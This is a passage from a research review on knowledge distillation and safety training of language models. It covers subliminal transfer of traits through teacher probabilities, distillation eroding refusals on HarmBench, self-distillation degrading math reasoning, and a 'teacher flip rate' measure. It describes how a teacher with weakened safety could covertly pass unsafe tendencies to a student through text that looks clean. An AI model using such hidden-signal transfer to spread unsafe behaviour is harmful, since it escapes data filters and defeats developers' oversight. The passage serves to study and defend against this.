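The teacher's probabilities carried much of the signal that the text filter had missed. Words related to the animal appeared among the teacher's ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as among the original model's. When training used only the ten most likely tokens and excluded animal names, transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but did not stop. By analogy, a teacher with weakened safety might raise a student's probability of "Sure" even when the training text contains nothing harmful.

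Sampled text is also hard to clean. In Pythia, random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's first numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer. The signal can also be concentrated in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) analysed answers from biased Qwen models and found that five tokens per answer held about 70% of the measured difference between biased and neutral prompts.

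These preferences for bears or owls are far simpler than a tendency to refuse, and most of the detailed tests used tiny models. But the concern also applies beyond language models. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation passes on a teacher's errors disproportionately, and that this effect grows as training relies more on the teacher.

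### Distributions compared with text

*To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous ICLR 2026 submission, compares how the two kinds of target affect safety. Zhang and colleagues report in their multilingual study that it found both can make a model less safe, and that matching probabilities causes 50% more damage than training on responses. Their summary doesn't name the models, give the underlying rates, or state whether 50% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The figure is therefore a reason for concern, but it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

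Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) provide a more detailed comparison in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They trained three small chat models on about 15,000 ordinary instructions. The teacher was a larger model from the same family. Their distillation loss gave equal weight to cross-entropy on the stored answer and forward KL from the teacher, while the SFT runs used the stored answers alone. They ran each method once with the model's usual chat format and once with plain text. The table shows the share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded.

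| Model | Before | Plain text: SFT | Plain text: distillation | Chat format: SFT | Chat format: distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 12.2% | 29.8% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6% | 20.4% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Distillation damaged Llama much more than SFT did, but results were mixed for Gemma and nearly equal for Qwen. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, the two methods were within about two points of each other, except for Gemma with plain text, where SFT did more damage. Both methods improved ordinary instruction-following by about the same amount, so differences in how well the students learned the task don't explain the safety results.

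The teacher's prompt format also had a large effect. When the Llama student used the chat format but the teacher read plain text, 13.4% of attacks succeeded instead of 39.8%. Budathoki and colleagues think the student's format caused most of the damage, but in their Llama results the teacher's format had just as large an effect.

These students learned to follow harmless instructions, not to refuse, so the results concern the loss of existing refusals. They show that adding a teacher's distribution to the training doesn't reliably protect a model's other behaviour and can do considerable harm.

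### When the teacher sees the answer

Distillation can harm the student even when the teacher is an exact copy of it. In self-distillation, the teacher usually has extra context, such as an instruction or a worked solution. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that giving the teacher a correct solution can make the student much worse at mathematics.

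R1-Distill-7B first attempted 100 problems that it usually got wrong. Without help, its answers averaged 13,054 tokens and contained about 183 words that often signal doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe". With the full solution in its prompt, its answers averaged 1,873 tokens and contained about 9 such words. A student model that imitates these shorter answers learns to be brief and confident without having seen the solution that justified the confidence.

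In the main experiment, the student was trained to match a frozen teacher's distributions on answers the student had written. When the teacher's prompt included the full solution, the student's performance fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, two sets of competition problems. Reinforcement learning on the same training problems slightly improved both scores. The damage was smaller when the prompt included only the final write-up, without the long reasoning behind it.

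Updating the teacher during training made the losses worse. As the student became more confident, so did the teacher, which then made the student even more confident. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of such failures in mathematical training, groups their causes into three categories: where the training signal applies, what input the teacher receives, and how the signal changes over time.

Kim and colleagues also trained the model on its own stored answers, using SFT. Each of the two datasets had 800 correct answers.

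| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Own answers, written without help | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Own answers, written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Fixed texts did at least as much damage as distributions when their writer had seen the solution, but little when it hadn't. The harm therefore came mainly from the writer's access to the solution, rather than from whether the target was a fixed text or a distribution.

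Simply telling a model not to express doubt when it writes its training answers may have a similar effect. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), the same group trained two models on 800 correct answers that the models had written under that instruction. AIME 2024 scores fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% for the other. The test has only 30 problems, so these drops amount to two and four problems.

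Self-distillation worked well on narrow tasks. On a chemistry dataset with only six main types of question, it produced shorter answers and better scores than reinforcement learning. In mathematics, training on up to 128 problems quickly raised scores on those problems, but performance on other problems fell, and it fell further when the training set was smaller.

Refusal training is also narrow, and an instruction to refuse gives the teacher the right decision without it having to work out whether a request is harmful. The student could then learn to refuse without checking. OPSA mostly preserved reasoning, so this harm isn't inevitable, but the risk is a reason to test how the instruction affects the teacher's reasoning as well as its refusals.

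### Testing a teacher before training

Like ThinkSafe, on-policy self-distillation cannot teach a model to refuse unless some instruction makes the frozen copy refuse. If the instruction used does not, training will pass on only its other effects, such as a change of tone.

For OPSA, Fu and colleagues tested this in advance with the *teacher flip rate*, the share of harmful prompts for which an instruction changes the frozen model's answer from unsafe to safe. If the model answers 60 of 100 harmful prompts unsafely and an instruction makes 45 of those answers safe, the flip rate is 45%. They tried 30 instructions that varied in strength, length, framing, specificity and response style, and chose the one with the highest flip rate.

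To check the measure, they trained three models with three instructions each, covering flip rates from 9% to 78%. In every model, a higher flip rate led to fewer harmful answers after training, with no matching rise in over-refusal. Three instructions per model is a small sample, but the consistent order suggests that the measure is useful. A developer can also use it to reject a poor teacher without training a model.

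The flip rate can't exceed the share of prompts that the model originally answers unsafely, so a low rate may mean that the instruction is weak or that the model is already fairly safe. The rate also doesn't cover harmless prompts, so an instruction that makes the teacher refuse everything could get the best possible score. Developers should therefore measure the teacher's over-refusal as well.

The test also lets the teacher begin its own answer, whereas in on-policy training it must correct answers that the student has already started, perhaps with "Sure, here is". A teacher that refuses from the beginning may still continue a harmful answer once it is under way. Measuring the teacher's behaviour after such openings would match training more closely.

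When every instruction fails, the obvious alternative is to use stored refusals written by people or another model. These have the drawbacks of text unfamiliar to the model being trained, but they contain the behaviour the developer wants. When an instruction fails on only some prompts, the developer can repair the stored targets, as López-Ávila and colleagues did.

### Costs and access

Lee and colleagues' training times showed that the largest share of compute goes to sampling new answers during training rather than to using distributions. But storing the distributions can take a lot of space. Pythia's vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, so a 200-token answer has about 10 million probabilities, compared with 200 token IDs for the text alone. To avoid storing them all, developers can run the teacher during training to compute the probabilities, or store only the few most likely at each position.

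Such shortcuts can change what the student learns. Tang and colleagues found that keeping only the 5 to 30 most likely tokens transferred more of the unwanted animal preference than keeping the whole vocabulary. When they kept only the most likely token, every student's perplexity on ordinary text rose to more than five times the original model's. A single-token target is effectively a rigid target, so this result is evidence against rigid targets. However, always choosing the most likely token is an extreme case, and the training text was general prose, not refusals.

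Access to the teacher is more limited when it is a commercial model. OpenAI does not reveal o1-mini's token probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues could train only on its text. Self-distillation avoids this problem for anyone who has the model's weights, but the only teacher is then the model itself.

The teacher and student also need compatible vocabularies. One model may treat "Sorry" as a single token while another splits it in two, so their distributions can't be compared token by token. For models from different families, Tang and colleagues used only the tokens on which both vocabularies agreed. Stored text avoids this problem because each model can split it in its own way.

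### When exact wording matters

A fixed refusal is preferable when the exact wording is required. A service might need to show a legally approved notice, or another program might detect refusals by looking for a specific sentence. If a model gives each token of a 20-token notice a probability of 0.99, sampling produces the exact notice only 82% of the time. Training towards a fixed text can push those probabilities closer to 1.

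Targets close to the original model's distribution also work poorly for teaching wording that the original would almost never produce. Similarly, a KL penalty stopped models from learning swapped arithmetic operators. The developer could instruct a teacher to repeat the notice exactly, but the teacher would then put nearly all its probability on one token at each step, making its targets almost the same as rigid ones.

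A model that responds predictably to expected prompts may not do so on others. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' DAT models, for example, often broke down when a response didn't begin with the learned refusal. A developer who needs exact wording could reduce this risk by training the model to produce a short marker and having ordinary software replace it with the full notice. The model would then need to learn only a few fixed tokens, and the developer could change the notice without retraining.
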